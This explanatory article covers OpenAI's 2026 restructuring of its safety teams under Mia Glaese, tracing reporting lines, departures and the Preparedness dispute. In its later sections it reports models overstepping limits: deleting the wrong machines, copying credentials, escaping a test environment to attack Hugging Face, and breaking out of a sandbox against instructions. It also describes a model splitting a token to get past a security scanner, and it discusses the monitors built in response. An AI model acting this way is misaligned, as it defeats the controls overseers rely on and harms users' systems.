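# OpenAI's July 2026 merger of its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese

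## OpenAI's safety teams before July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, an executive who already ran its alignment research. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. Zeff (2026) reported the change in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, a WIRED article based on a memo to staff from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Chen argued that safety staff should work alongside model developers from an early stage. Critics say a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

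The dispute is about reporting lines, the chains of managers to whom teams answer and who settle their disagreements. If a tester wants another two weeks, a product manager wants to launch on Tuesday, and they cannot agree, the decision goes to someone who manages both, whose priorities then count for a lot. At OpenAI this was often Mira Murati, the chief technology officer until autumn 2024. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, described her as frequently settling disputes between safety-first researchers and a more eager commercial team. Meyer's example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI's staff had nine days to test for safety before launch.

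A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A safety evaluation tests what harm a model could do or help someone do, and developers normally run it before release. By April 2025, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had each concluded from such tests that their best models were close to giving non-experts meaningful help with biological weapons, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Developers publish evaluation results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model.

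A developer has some freedom to decide which of its models count as frontier models, and this can determine whether it publishes a system card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Obsolete compared this with the earlier release of Deep Research, OpenAI's web-searching tool, which came out weeks before its safety report. That report classed the tool as a frontier model.

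### What each team did

Safety systems is the OpenAI organization that works on safeguards and safety evaluations for the company's models. One of its job adverts, *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training*, describes the aim as making sure that the best models "can be safely deployed to the real world". A typical task is to train a model to keep to its rules when a user tries to trick it, without making it refuse harmless requests or lose ability elsewhere. The researcher also puts new methods into OpenAI's core model training, so part of safety systems was already working on the models themselves well before the merger.

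Alignment is research on making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. OpenAI listed it as a separate department, and the duties in its job posting *Researcher, Alignment* are mostly experiments. One is to train a model to be calibrated, so that about nine in ten of the answers it reports with 90 percent confidence are right. Another is to find out how alignment changes as developers add computing power and data. A subgroup, which recruited through the posting *Researcher, Alignment Science*, works on getting models to check what they have done and report their limitations honestly.

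Preparedness is OpenAI's work on measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from its models, and also the name of the team that does it. The team follows the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The first version covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's job advert *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* divides the work into measurement, mitigation and coordination. For example, staff attack OpenAI's own safeguards as a hacker would, with new exploits or an automated chain of tools, and then fix the weaknesses they find. Another advert, *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, includes measuring how often the safeguards block legitimate customers and how often they miss real harm.

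These kinds of work overlap. Safety systems staff do research that would also fit in alignment, and the Preparedness brief includes safeguards against misaligned models as well as malicious users. Preparedness is the most closely tied to release decisions. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, it wanted someone to ensure that evaluation results "directly inform launch decisions". Unlike a failed alignment experiment, a bad result in Preparedness may delay a product, so the team's place in the company matters more than its small size would suggest.

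### Who led them

In May 2024, OpenAI's board of directors formed a Safety and Security Committee to oversee the company's safety work. Along with directors, the committee included three safety leaders (OpenAI, 2024): Lilian Weng, head of safety systems; John Schulman, a cofounder and head of alignment science; and Aleksander Mądry, head of Preparedness. All three had left those posts by the end of November.

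The safety systems team had the smoothest succession. Weng resigned in November 2024 after almost seven years at OpenAI and later helped found Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's new company. Heidecke took over and led the team until the merger in July 2026.

The leadership of alignment changed more abruptly. Goldman and Kahn (2024) identified Jan Leike as head of alignment in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike resigned in May 2024. Schulman then became head of alignment science and left for Anthropic that August. Glaese was head of alignment by July 2026, though it is unclear when Glaese took the post.

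The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in late 2023, had by far the most unsettled history, with changes in both its leaders and its reporting line. OpenAI wrote in an early, undated job advert, *Research Engineer, Preparedness*, that the team "reports directly to our CTO", presumably Murati. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to work on AI reasoning, without announcing it publicly. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any real power. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him as head of the team, with Tejal Patwardhan running it day to day. In spring 2025 Candela stepped down to become, in his words, "an intern" on a team building health-care applications.

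An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams now shared Preparedness's work, and that the company had gathered its governance under the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. Eight months later OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness. The job was in safety systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and had a base salary of up to $555,000. On February 3, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman gave it to Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic, according to Tang, in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on changes across the company.

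In June 2026 OpenAI's recruiters were still describing Preparedness as part of safety systems. Over about two and a half years, the team had gone from reporting directly to the chief technology officer, through a period without a head, to sitting one level down in Heidecke's organization. Preparedness would now also report up to whoever managed Heidecke.

### Heidecke, Glaese, Jain and Chen

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst. The Next Web lists his subjects as alignment, rule-based rewards (a way of using written rules to train a model) and the evaluations Preparedness uses to test for dangerous capabilities. His teams assessed each model's risks before release and worked to reduce them.

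Jain came to safety from computer vision. According to a personal home page, Jain did a doctorate at MIT with Mądry as adviser, worked earlier at Tesla Autopilot, and went on to lead OpenAI's safety training team, which trains the models the company ships "to be both safe and reliable". The same page mentions research on teaching models to reason about safety, on the safety of models that act as agents, and on deception by models. Jain, the interim head of safety systems, had thus spent the preceding years changing models during training, which is close to what Chen wanted from the whole organization.

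Glaese was vice president of research as well as head of alignment. OpenAI has published little about what that job covered, and the available descriptions are secondhand. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Mia Glaese*, Glaese led teams on alignment, capability evaluations and human data (the examples and judgments that people supply for training). Summify's *Mia Glaese*, a short unsigned profile, also lists Codex, OpenAI's coding product. If that is right, Glaese was responsible for building a major product before taking charge of the teams that judge whether products are safe.

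Three of the four had published together before the merger. *Deliberative Alignment*, a paper on a method for making models reason about safety rules before they answer, has fifteen authors, including Jain, Heidecke and Glaese (listed as Amelia Glaese).

Chen's background is in building models. According to NeuronFeed's unsigned profile *Mark Chen*, he joined OpenAI in 2018 and worked on the image generator DALL-E, on Codex and on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. His job as chief research officer included safety from early on. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (March 2025), Altman wrote that Chen would "push the frontier in capability and safety" and bring research and product development closer together. Altman did not say which safety teams, if any, would report to Chen.

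### Three teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The team was to work out in under four years how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist. Both left in May 2024, and Leike publicly complained about the company's priorities. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024) reports. The Obsolete Newsletter, citing Fortune, wrote that OpenAI never delivered the promised computing power.

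The remaining members moved to other research teams, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article. OpenAI said the work would continue in its research unit under Schulman, Gulf News reported. Schulman left within three months, and many others left that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained by August. That is one former employee's count, but Meyer also put the loss at around half.

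The AGI Readiness team was a policy team that studied how OpenAI and society could prepare for AGI, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after six years, mainly to publish more freely, and OpenAI disbanded the team as he left. According to his farewell message, which The Obsolete Newsletter printed, the economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the other staff moved to teams that Brundage did not name. He was also arranging for Joshua Achiam, who was then forming a group called Mission Alignment, to take over some projects.

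Altman had announced Achiam's Mission Alignment team that September, on the day Murati said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It was not an alignment research team, despite its name. The only documented handover to it was from AGI Readiness, and Superalignment's technical work had gone to Schulman, so The Next Web seems wrong to call it Superalignment's successor. In early 2026 OpenAI closed Mission Alignment and moved its seven employees to other teams. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*, the company described the reshuffle as routine and did not say where they had gone. Achiam became chief futurist, and announced his departure from OpenAI in July 2026, the same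 week as Heidecke.

Superalignment was the only one of the three closed teams that worked mainly on technical safety research, and the only one whose staff are known to have ended up in research, so the closures should not all be treated as precedents for the merger.

### Was July 2026 the second merger?

The Next Web wrote that OpenAI's July reorganization put its safety organization under a research lead for the second time in less than two years. It did not identify the first instance, and the claim cannot be confirmed.

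The end of Superalignment most resembles the merger, because OpenAI handed safety work to its research unit. But it happened 26 months before the merger and involved only one team, while safety systems and Preparedness stayed under their own heads. OpenAI broke up AGI Readiness within the two years before the merger, but that team's economists went to the chief economist, and no source shows the rest moving to a research lead. Chen's promotion in March 2025, also within those two years, gave a research executive some responsibility for safety, but OpenAI announced no change in who managed the safety teams.

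金融界's list of departed safety leaders gives Weng's title as vice president of research and safety, the same title that The Next Web describes as newly created for Glaese. Weng left twenty months before the merger, so OpenAI had already combined research and safety in one executive's title. The list doesn't include the date Weng received the title or describe the teams that came with it. Weng had also risen through safety systems, which makes "research lead" an odd description.

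Safety and research may have been less separate before July than the word "merger" implies. In an advert for a technical lead in safety research, still online in June 2026, OpenAI told applicants that they would work with "the rest of the research organization". This suggests that safety research was already part of that organization, but a phrase in a job advert is weak evidence, and it doesn't show who Heidecke reported to.

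## What the July 2026 reorganization changed

Heidecke probably reported to a research executive for several months before the merger. On March 24, 2026, Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams, as Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati reported in The Information. He wanted to concentrate on supply chains, raising capital and building data centers. A day later, iTnews' *OpenAI Drops AI Video Tool Sora* (2026) also reported that the two teams no longer answered directly to him.

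Two smaller publications report where the teams went. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, citing The Information, says safety went to Chen and security to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *OpenAI's Five Headline Blitz Reveals Its Real Strategic Pivot*, by the newsletter writer oswarld, gives the same division and places the safety teams inside Chen's research organization. Both accounts may rely on the same article, so they are weaker evidence than two independent reports.

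If they are right, safety joined research in March, and the July change put Glaese between the safety teams and Chen. The July change would then be a reorganization within research, and most of what people have called the merger would have happened before it.

The March move may also be the earlier merger that The Next Web counted but did not identify. This is a guess, but the move fits better than anything OpenAI did in 2024 or 2025 because it put a research executive in charge of the safety teams as a whole.

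None of the March reports names Heidecke. As head of safety systems, he probably reported to Altman until March 24 and to Chen afterwards, but he could have reported through another executive. It is also unclear how long Altman had overseen safety himself, though Preparedness, at least, was originally under the chief technology officer.

### Chen's memo and his statement to WIRED

Zeff's article appeared on the evening of Friday, July 10. In the memo that Zeff saw, Chen put Glaese in charge of the safety teams and gave her the title of vice president of research and safety. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. Zeff does not say whether Chen announced Jain's appointment in the same memo.

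Chen also sent WIRED a statement in which he thanked Heidecke and said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web wrongly described this statement as part of Chen's note to employees. The parts of the memo that Zeff quotes or summarizes cover new managers and coordination problems, but not a larger role for safety work in launch decisions. Chen may have mentioned that elsewhere in the memo, which WIRED did not print in full.

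According to 金融界, Business Insider obtained a further statement three days later in which OpenAI said Glaese would bring safety work deeper into the various research teams. This suggests a change in where safety staff work day to day as well as who manages them, but OpenAI did not say how many people would move or which teams they would join. The Next Web reported that the company was looking for a permanent replacement for Heidecke.

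Jackson Chen's Engadget article, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026), instead gave the impression that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the role. Zeff's account is more precise. Glaese took over the level above Heidecke's old post, which continued under Jain.

### When it happened

In the week of July 6 to 10, Heidecke told staff that he was leaving. The memo's exact date is unknown. Zeff writes that the departure followed the reorganization. The Next Web gives both orders, putting the restructuring first in its opening sentence and Heidecke's exit first in the line under its headline. The two were probably almost simultaneous. If Chen named Jain in the memo, Chen already knew that Heidecke was giving up the post.

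Zeff reports no reason for Heidecke's departure. Heidecke may have left because the change had demoted him, or OpenAI may have made the change because he was leaving, but the known dates are too imprecise to favor either explanation.

His last day is uncertain too. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentary from aidatumpoint, gives the only date, the end of July, but cites no source. By August 17 news reports were listing him among the people who had left, so the date is plausible.

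OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, its most capable model at the time for coding with little supervision, in the same week. Heidecke's teams would have done most of the safety work on that model before the reorganization. The company said GPT-5.6 showed worrying misaligned behavior compared with earlier models, but the reorganization can't have caused this because it was a few days old at most.

### Who reported to whom

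The table shows the reporting lines before and after each change. "Probably" marks a link that no one at OpenAI has confirmed in the published reports.

| Team or person | Before March 24, 2026 | March 24 to early July | After Chen's memo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams as a whole | Altman | Probably Chen | Glaese | The Information on Altman, Intelligibberish and oswarld on Chen, Zeff on Glaese |
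| Head of safety systems | Heidecke, probably under Altman | Heidecke, probably under Chen | Jain, under Glaese | Inferred until July, then Zeff |
| Head of Preparedness | Scandinaro from February, probably under Heidecke | Scandinaro, probably under Heidecke | Probably Scandinaro under Jain until the end of July, then several leaders under Jain | OpenAI's job advert, then a spokesperson's statement in August |
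| Glaese | Unknown | Probably Chen | Probably Chen | aidatumpoint, without a source |
| Security teams | Altman | Probably Brockman | No reported change | The Information on Altman, Intelligibberish and oswarld on Brockman |

Glaese's own reporting line is the least certain in the table, because Zeff does not identify her manager. It is very likely Chen, because he ran research, Glaese was a vice president of research, and he announced her new job himself.

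Together, the two changes put safety staff much further from the chief executive. At the start of March, the head of Preparedness probably had one manager, Heidecke, between himself and Altman. By August, a leader for biological risk probably had three: Jain, Glaese and Chen. Staff can skip levels to raise a warning. Altman had said in February that he planned to work with Scandinaro directly, and staff can also go to a committee such as the Safety Advisory Group. But someone who follows the ordinary chain now has to persuade three people before the chief executive hears of a problem, and any of them may decide it isn't serious enough to pass on.

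The changes also affect who settles disputes between safety staff and the researchers training a model. Until March, the lowest-level manager over both groups was probably Altman. After March it was Chen, and since July it has been Glaese when the researchers also report to Glaese.

Brockman was already leading the product teams, according to Zeff, and in July he also took on the strategy for selling their products. He and Chen run separate parts of the company, so if a safety tester and a product manager disagree, the lowest manager above both is probably still Altman, as it was at the start of the year. Heidecke, whose whole job was safety, used to argue the tester's case at that level. Now Chen, who is also responsible for getting the next model built, would normally do it.

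### Is Jain the permanent head?

In July, Jain was "interim head of safety systems". On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" in a comment to The Next Web for its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

The missing word "systems" probably means little, since WIRED's headline also shortened Heidecke's formal title, head of safety systems. The missing "interim" is more suggestive, because the spokesperson was correcting a news story and had good reason to get titles right. But the comment was about Preparedness, and it did not announce an appointment or mention the search for a permanent head. It is unclear whether OpenAI has ended that search.

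The spokesperson did not mention Glaese either, and nothing in the comment suggests that Jain had stopped reporting to Glaese. While the post is temporary, Jain's prospects presumably depend partly on Glaese's opinion, which makes it awkward for Jain to oppose a release that Glaese supports.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, about three weeks after Chen's memo. According to TNW, the newspaper wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI itself described the change as "streamlining", according to TNW, and the word appears in the headline of a report by Dent (2026), *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining'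 process*. OpenAI was preparing to go public at the time, and Altman had told staff to cut back on side projects.

OpenAI denied the story on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. TNW put the denial at the top of its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

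The two accounts agree on most of the facts. TNW itself noted no dispute that OpenAI divided the work by subject and that senior people now lead the separate parts. Both accounts also fit what happened to Scandinaro, who stayed at OpenAI and now studies the implications of AI that can repeatedly improve itself. That subject is close to the last field on the spokesperson's list, so he may be one of the leaders under Jain, although the spokesperson did not name them.

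Whether Preparedness was "disbanded" depends on what counts as a team. If a team is a group of people doing related work under one executive, Preparedness still exists, because all of its parts report up to Jain. If a team needs a head whose main job is that work, Preparedness seems to have ended when Scandinaro changed jobs, unless OpenAI appointed a successor without saying so. The spokesperson's answer would be accurate under the first definition but misleading under the second.

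Having no single head of Preparedness would matter most for coordination. Testing whether a model can help with a virus and testing whether it can break into a network require different experts, who can work well under different leaders. But suppose a model falls just short of the danger level in both fields. Each leader might report an acceptable result, and someone else would have to ask whether the two abilities are more dangerous together, since the model could, for instance, help a user steal a laboratory's data and then use it. That question used to belong naturally to the head of Preparedness, and now presumably falls to Jain, who also has to run the rest of safety systems. TNW's complaint that no single team has the whole picture is therefore reasonable, even though a single executive does.

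Accounts also differ on where the new leaders work, which may matter more than the disagreement about the word. TNW wrote in its original article that decisions about dangerous models had passed to senior people "inside the teams shipping the product". IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, similarly says the work is going to existing business teams. If so, people who test for catastrophic risks might answer to managers with products to launch. According to the spokesperson, they answer to Jain, within the safety organization.

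TNW's later summary of the Financial Times report mentions only "existing teams", which fits either account. OpenAI's version is more credible on this point because its spokesperson was specific about the reporting line, and hundreds of employees could check the statement. The statement leaves open whether the specialists work among product staff day to day while formally reporting to Jain.

OpenAI had already run Preparedness without a head once, between Candela's exit and Scandinaro's arrival. Its decision to recruit a new head suggests that it found the shared arrangement inadequate, and it may reach that conclusion again.

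Critics connected the change to earlier concerns about safety at OpenAI. Leike repeated his 2024 complaint, telling the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products". He had left the company more than two years earlier, so his comment is better evidence of a lasting disagreement than of how Preparedness worked in August 2026. TNW noted that the change came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, but acknowledged that the timing does not prove a connection.

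### Who else left that summer

Achiam, the chief futurist, left after nine years of safety research at OpenAI. His last day was probably July 24. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported on July 9 that one of the company's top safety and policy executives would leave on July 24. That description fits Achiam's role better than Heidecke's, and WIRED did not break the news about Heidecke until July 10. Zeff gives no reason for Achiam's decision.

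Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, had left by August 17. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* presents the departure as Bakalar's own choice. TNW and IT之家 list Bakalar alongside Achiam and Heidecke, again without giving reasons. The available reports do not show whether the head of ethics had any role in release decisions, or who took over the job.

It is unconfirmed whether Sandhini Agarwal also left OpenAI in summer 2026, and neither TNW nor IT之家 lists Agarwal among the departures. Agarwal had been at the company for five years and chaired its Safety Advisory Group in spring 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A change of chair would directly affect how OpenAI reviews dangerous models.

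Counts of the safety leaders who have left OpenAI vary depending on who is considered one. Business Insider listed eight from recent years, according to 金融界, while aidatumpoint counted Heidecke as the fifth or sixth to leave in two years. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* includes Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health and left about a year after Brundage.

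Executives with no safety role were also leaving. Business Insider counted twelve departures in 2026 by mid-August, according to TNW. Fidji Simo, who ran the product organization, moved to a part-time advisory role in July because of a chronic illness. Brad Lightcap, who had served as finance chief and operating chief, left in August to start something new. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced her exit the same month after eight months in the job. The Financial Times reported that the repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff. Because turnover was high across the company, the safety departures alone are weak evidence that people left over safety, particularly since Heidecke, Achiam and Bakalar have no reported reasons for leaving.

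## OpenAI's case for placing safety under research

In the memo to staff, quoted by Zeff, Chen blamed the faster pace of work for "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In the statement to WIRED, Chen called for safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development" so that it would have more influence on decisions. The Next Web paraphrased this as including safety in model decisions from the start, instead of leaving it as a final check before launch.

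Brockman used similar language in August, after OpenAI divided up the Preparedness work at the end of July. He promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. He was talking about Preparedness rather than explaining the merger, but the similarity suggests a consistent policy. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before OpenAI launched its next model, Astra, he said that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development".

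If Brockman is right about the bottleneck, a research leader who wants the next model finished has a selfish reason to give safety work more people and computing power. OpenAI's strongest case is that the people who train models can fix many faults more easily than anyone else, that they now work too fast for a separate department to keep up, and that one manager over both safety and research can get the fixes made.

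### More experiments and less time to check them

OpenAI's figures support the claim about speed. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. By then, the research organization's coding agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Before June, the agents had done less work than the humans. More experiments mean more half-trained models that might misbehave, and more choices that researchers make before a safety team hears about them. However, these figures don't measure release cycles directly, and OpenAI's computing power also grew over the period.

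A fixed delay takes up a larger share of a shorter release cycle. If final safety tests take two weeks, for example, they account for about 8 percent of a 26-week cycle but a quarter of an eight-week one. The same applies to the time a request takes to go up one chain of managers and down another.

OpenAI has had at least one serious coordination failure. As misbehavior rose during training, an internal team noticed in late May that AI agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders handling a security incident in early July did not understand this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It is unclear which team noticed the behavior, or whether a common manager would have helped.

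### Why some faults are cheaper to fix in training

Models like GPT-5.6 get much of their behavior from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the grader checks only whether the task got done, an agent that deletes the wrong files along the way scores as well as one that stops to ask. A safety team involved in training can change the grader or add tasks in which asking is the right thing to do, while a team brought in afterwards is mostly limited to adding safeguards around the model, such as a cautious instruction, a filter or a permission screen.

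OpenAI gave earlier models extra instructions to be careful not to overwrite users' work. It trained GPT-5.6 to be careful instead, so that the model could work more independently without those instructions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it at finishing the task without overwriting anything. Training therefore replaced the instructions with little loss in performance, but it did not make the model safer on this test.

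OpenAI had to address a related fault after the launch. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had wiped users' home directories in "a handful" of cases, when people ran it with full access and no sandbox (a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can touch). OpenAI updated its documentation, steered users toward safer permission modes and added safeguards. Such measures are quick to introduce, but some work only if users choose a safer mode.

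Filters also inconvenience legitimate users. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they can hinder harmless work. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

### A hypothetical schedule

The schedule below is invented, but its stages loosely follow OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. One safety team joins in week 1 and another in week 13. The company plans to release the model at the end of week 14.

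| Weeks | Stage | Team that joins in week 1 | Team that joins in week 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Training | Tests unfinished versions; changes graders and training tasks | Not involved |
| 9–12 | Use by the company's own staff | Turns failures into new tests and further training | Not involved |
| 13–14 | Final safety tests | Checks earlier fixes; adjusts filters and monitoring | Can add instructions, filters and permission limits, or ask for a delay |

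Suppose researchers introduce a badly designed grader in week 3, and the model learns from it to delete files without asking. The early team notices at the end of that week. Researchers go back to the version saved at the end of week 2, correct the grader and repeat one week of training, which delays the release by a week.

The late team finds the same fault at the end of week 13. Going back to the same saved version would mean repeating six weeks of training, four of internal use and two of final tests, so the model would come out at the end of week 25, eleven weeks late. A shorter repair might take two weeks of extra training and two of repeated tests, delaying the release by three weeks. The company could also add a warning and a permission screen and release the model on time, which a product manager would probably prefer.

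The early team's advantage depends on the fault being visible in week 3. Some faults appear only when people use a nearly finished model for real work, and joining early saves much less time on those.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-5.6

OpenAI looked for misaligned behavior in GPT-5.6 by replaying its employees' coding sessions. Sol and GPT-5.5 each continued the same session openings with simulated tools, and an automated monitor rated the last turn from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines that level as behavior that a reasonable user would "likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the rate as about one in 400.

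OpenAI also saw this kind of behavior in ordinary internal use. One user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others, shut down what was running on them and removed working files. It later admitted that unsaved work might be gone. In another case, Sol copied login credentials from one machine to another without permission so that a job could keep running. OpenAI observed nothing at level 4, which it reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

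The company suspects that part of the cause is persistence, since Sol keeps going longer than GPT-5.5 at the highest reasoning settings. Customers want persistence, so the fault is hard to filter out after training, and OpenAI has to decide during training how much persistence to reward and when the model should give up. OpenAI described its work on the problem for future models as "spanning our safety, alignment, and post-training teams". Post-training is the stage that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant or agent. That description of the work is probably the best evidence in the system card in favor of the merger, because Glaese now manages both the safety and alignment teams.

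But OpenAI found the fault before the general release, and before it merged the teams. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, called the detection and reporting a positive sign about some of OpenAI's safety practices, according to Transformer. OpenAI then released the model and advised users to supervise it, particularly on long coding tasks. Chen's remedy of starting safety work earlier makes sense if safety staff came to the problem too late to change the training. It would have helped less if they had asked for more time and been refused, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone asked for more time.

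Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later said that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly better aligned than GPT‐5.6 Sol", SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. That would be expected if OpenAI's argument were right, but the company had also stepped up its alignment training after the attack on Hugging Face, so the reorganization may have had little to do with the improvement.

### Failures that existing tests missed

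Ten days after WIRED reported the merger, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It concerns an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored what happened. It paused access after the model misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had not caught.

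In one incident, staff had told the model to post its results on a training benchmark only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when faced with the sandbox restrictions, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then made the submission. In another incident, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so it split the token in two and reassembled it while the program was running. The model wrote in its reasoning that it did this to get past the scanner. A control that judges one action at a time can easily miss such a sequence, because each step may look acceptable by itself.

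OpenAI built new evaluations from these failures. Its staff had also noticed that models remembered instructions less well over long sessions, and training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. They added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When they replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those the safeguards missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

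This case supports close cooperation between safety staff and researchers. The evidence came from people using the model for their own work, and part of the fix was made in training. A safety team that waited for a finished product would have tested for the wrong things. In the hypothetical schedule, though, even the team that joined in week 1 would probably not have seen these failures until week 9 or later.

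The dates fit poorly with the argument about reporting lines. On July 20, OpenAI wrote that it had begun restoring access "several weeks ago", so it had probably found the failures, paused the model and made most of the repairs before Chen put Glaese in charge. Any cooperation this took would have happened under the old structure.

### What a new reporting line adds

Staff can work beside researchers every day and still report to someone else. The head of preparedness OpenAI sought in December 2025 was to sit in safety systems but work across research, policy and product teams, according to SiliconANGLE. Outsiders can also work this way. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes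 a secure workspace on site and a procedure for resolving disputes, and it does not require any of the four to join OpenAI's research organization.

A company can also connect teams with a rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that sends the most urgent alerts about a model's behavior to the safety, security and research teams together. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The security team probably reports to Brockman and the other two to Chen, so the rule covers teams under different executives. OpenAI's new requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training would also work under almost any reporting structure.

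The best answer to this objection is that a shared manager controls people and computing power. In the hypothetical schedule, correcting the grader delays the researchers by a week. A manager over both groups can order that delay, while a safety tester who reports elsewhere can only ask for it. Safety work also competes for computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the model activity it covers. A shared manager can also judge researchers partly on how their models behave, which makes it harder for them to treat safety as another department's job. TNW wrote that warnings may go to a central risk team "to be filed rather than acted on".

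The July merger may have added little of this, since Chen had probably managed both groups since March and could already have ordered the extra week. Glaese can now settle such a dispute one level below Chen if the researchers involved also report to Glaese. OpenAI has not said how much of post-training reports to Glaese. If very little does, an argument about a grader still goes to Chen.

Chen also promised safety a larger role in product and launch decisions. Joining research helps less with this, because Brockman runs the product teams. Glaese may have more influence over those teams than Heidecke did, because she is an executive whose researchers supply the models they sell, but neither Chen nor Brockman made this argument in their published remarks.

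The reorganization has also had drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization" that summer. Axios also confirms that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams there, left in July. People who have just changed managers or lost experienced colleagues need time to learn whom to call when something goes wrong, so a change meant to improve coordination may well make it worse for a few months.

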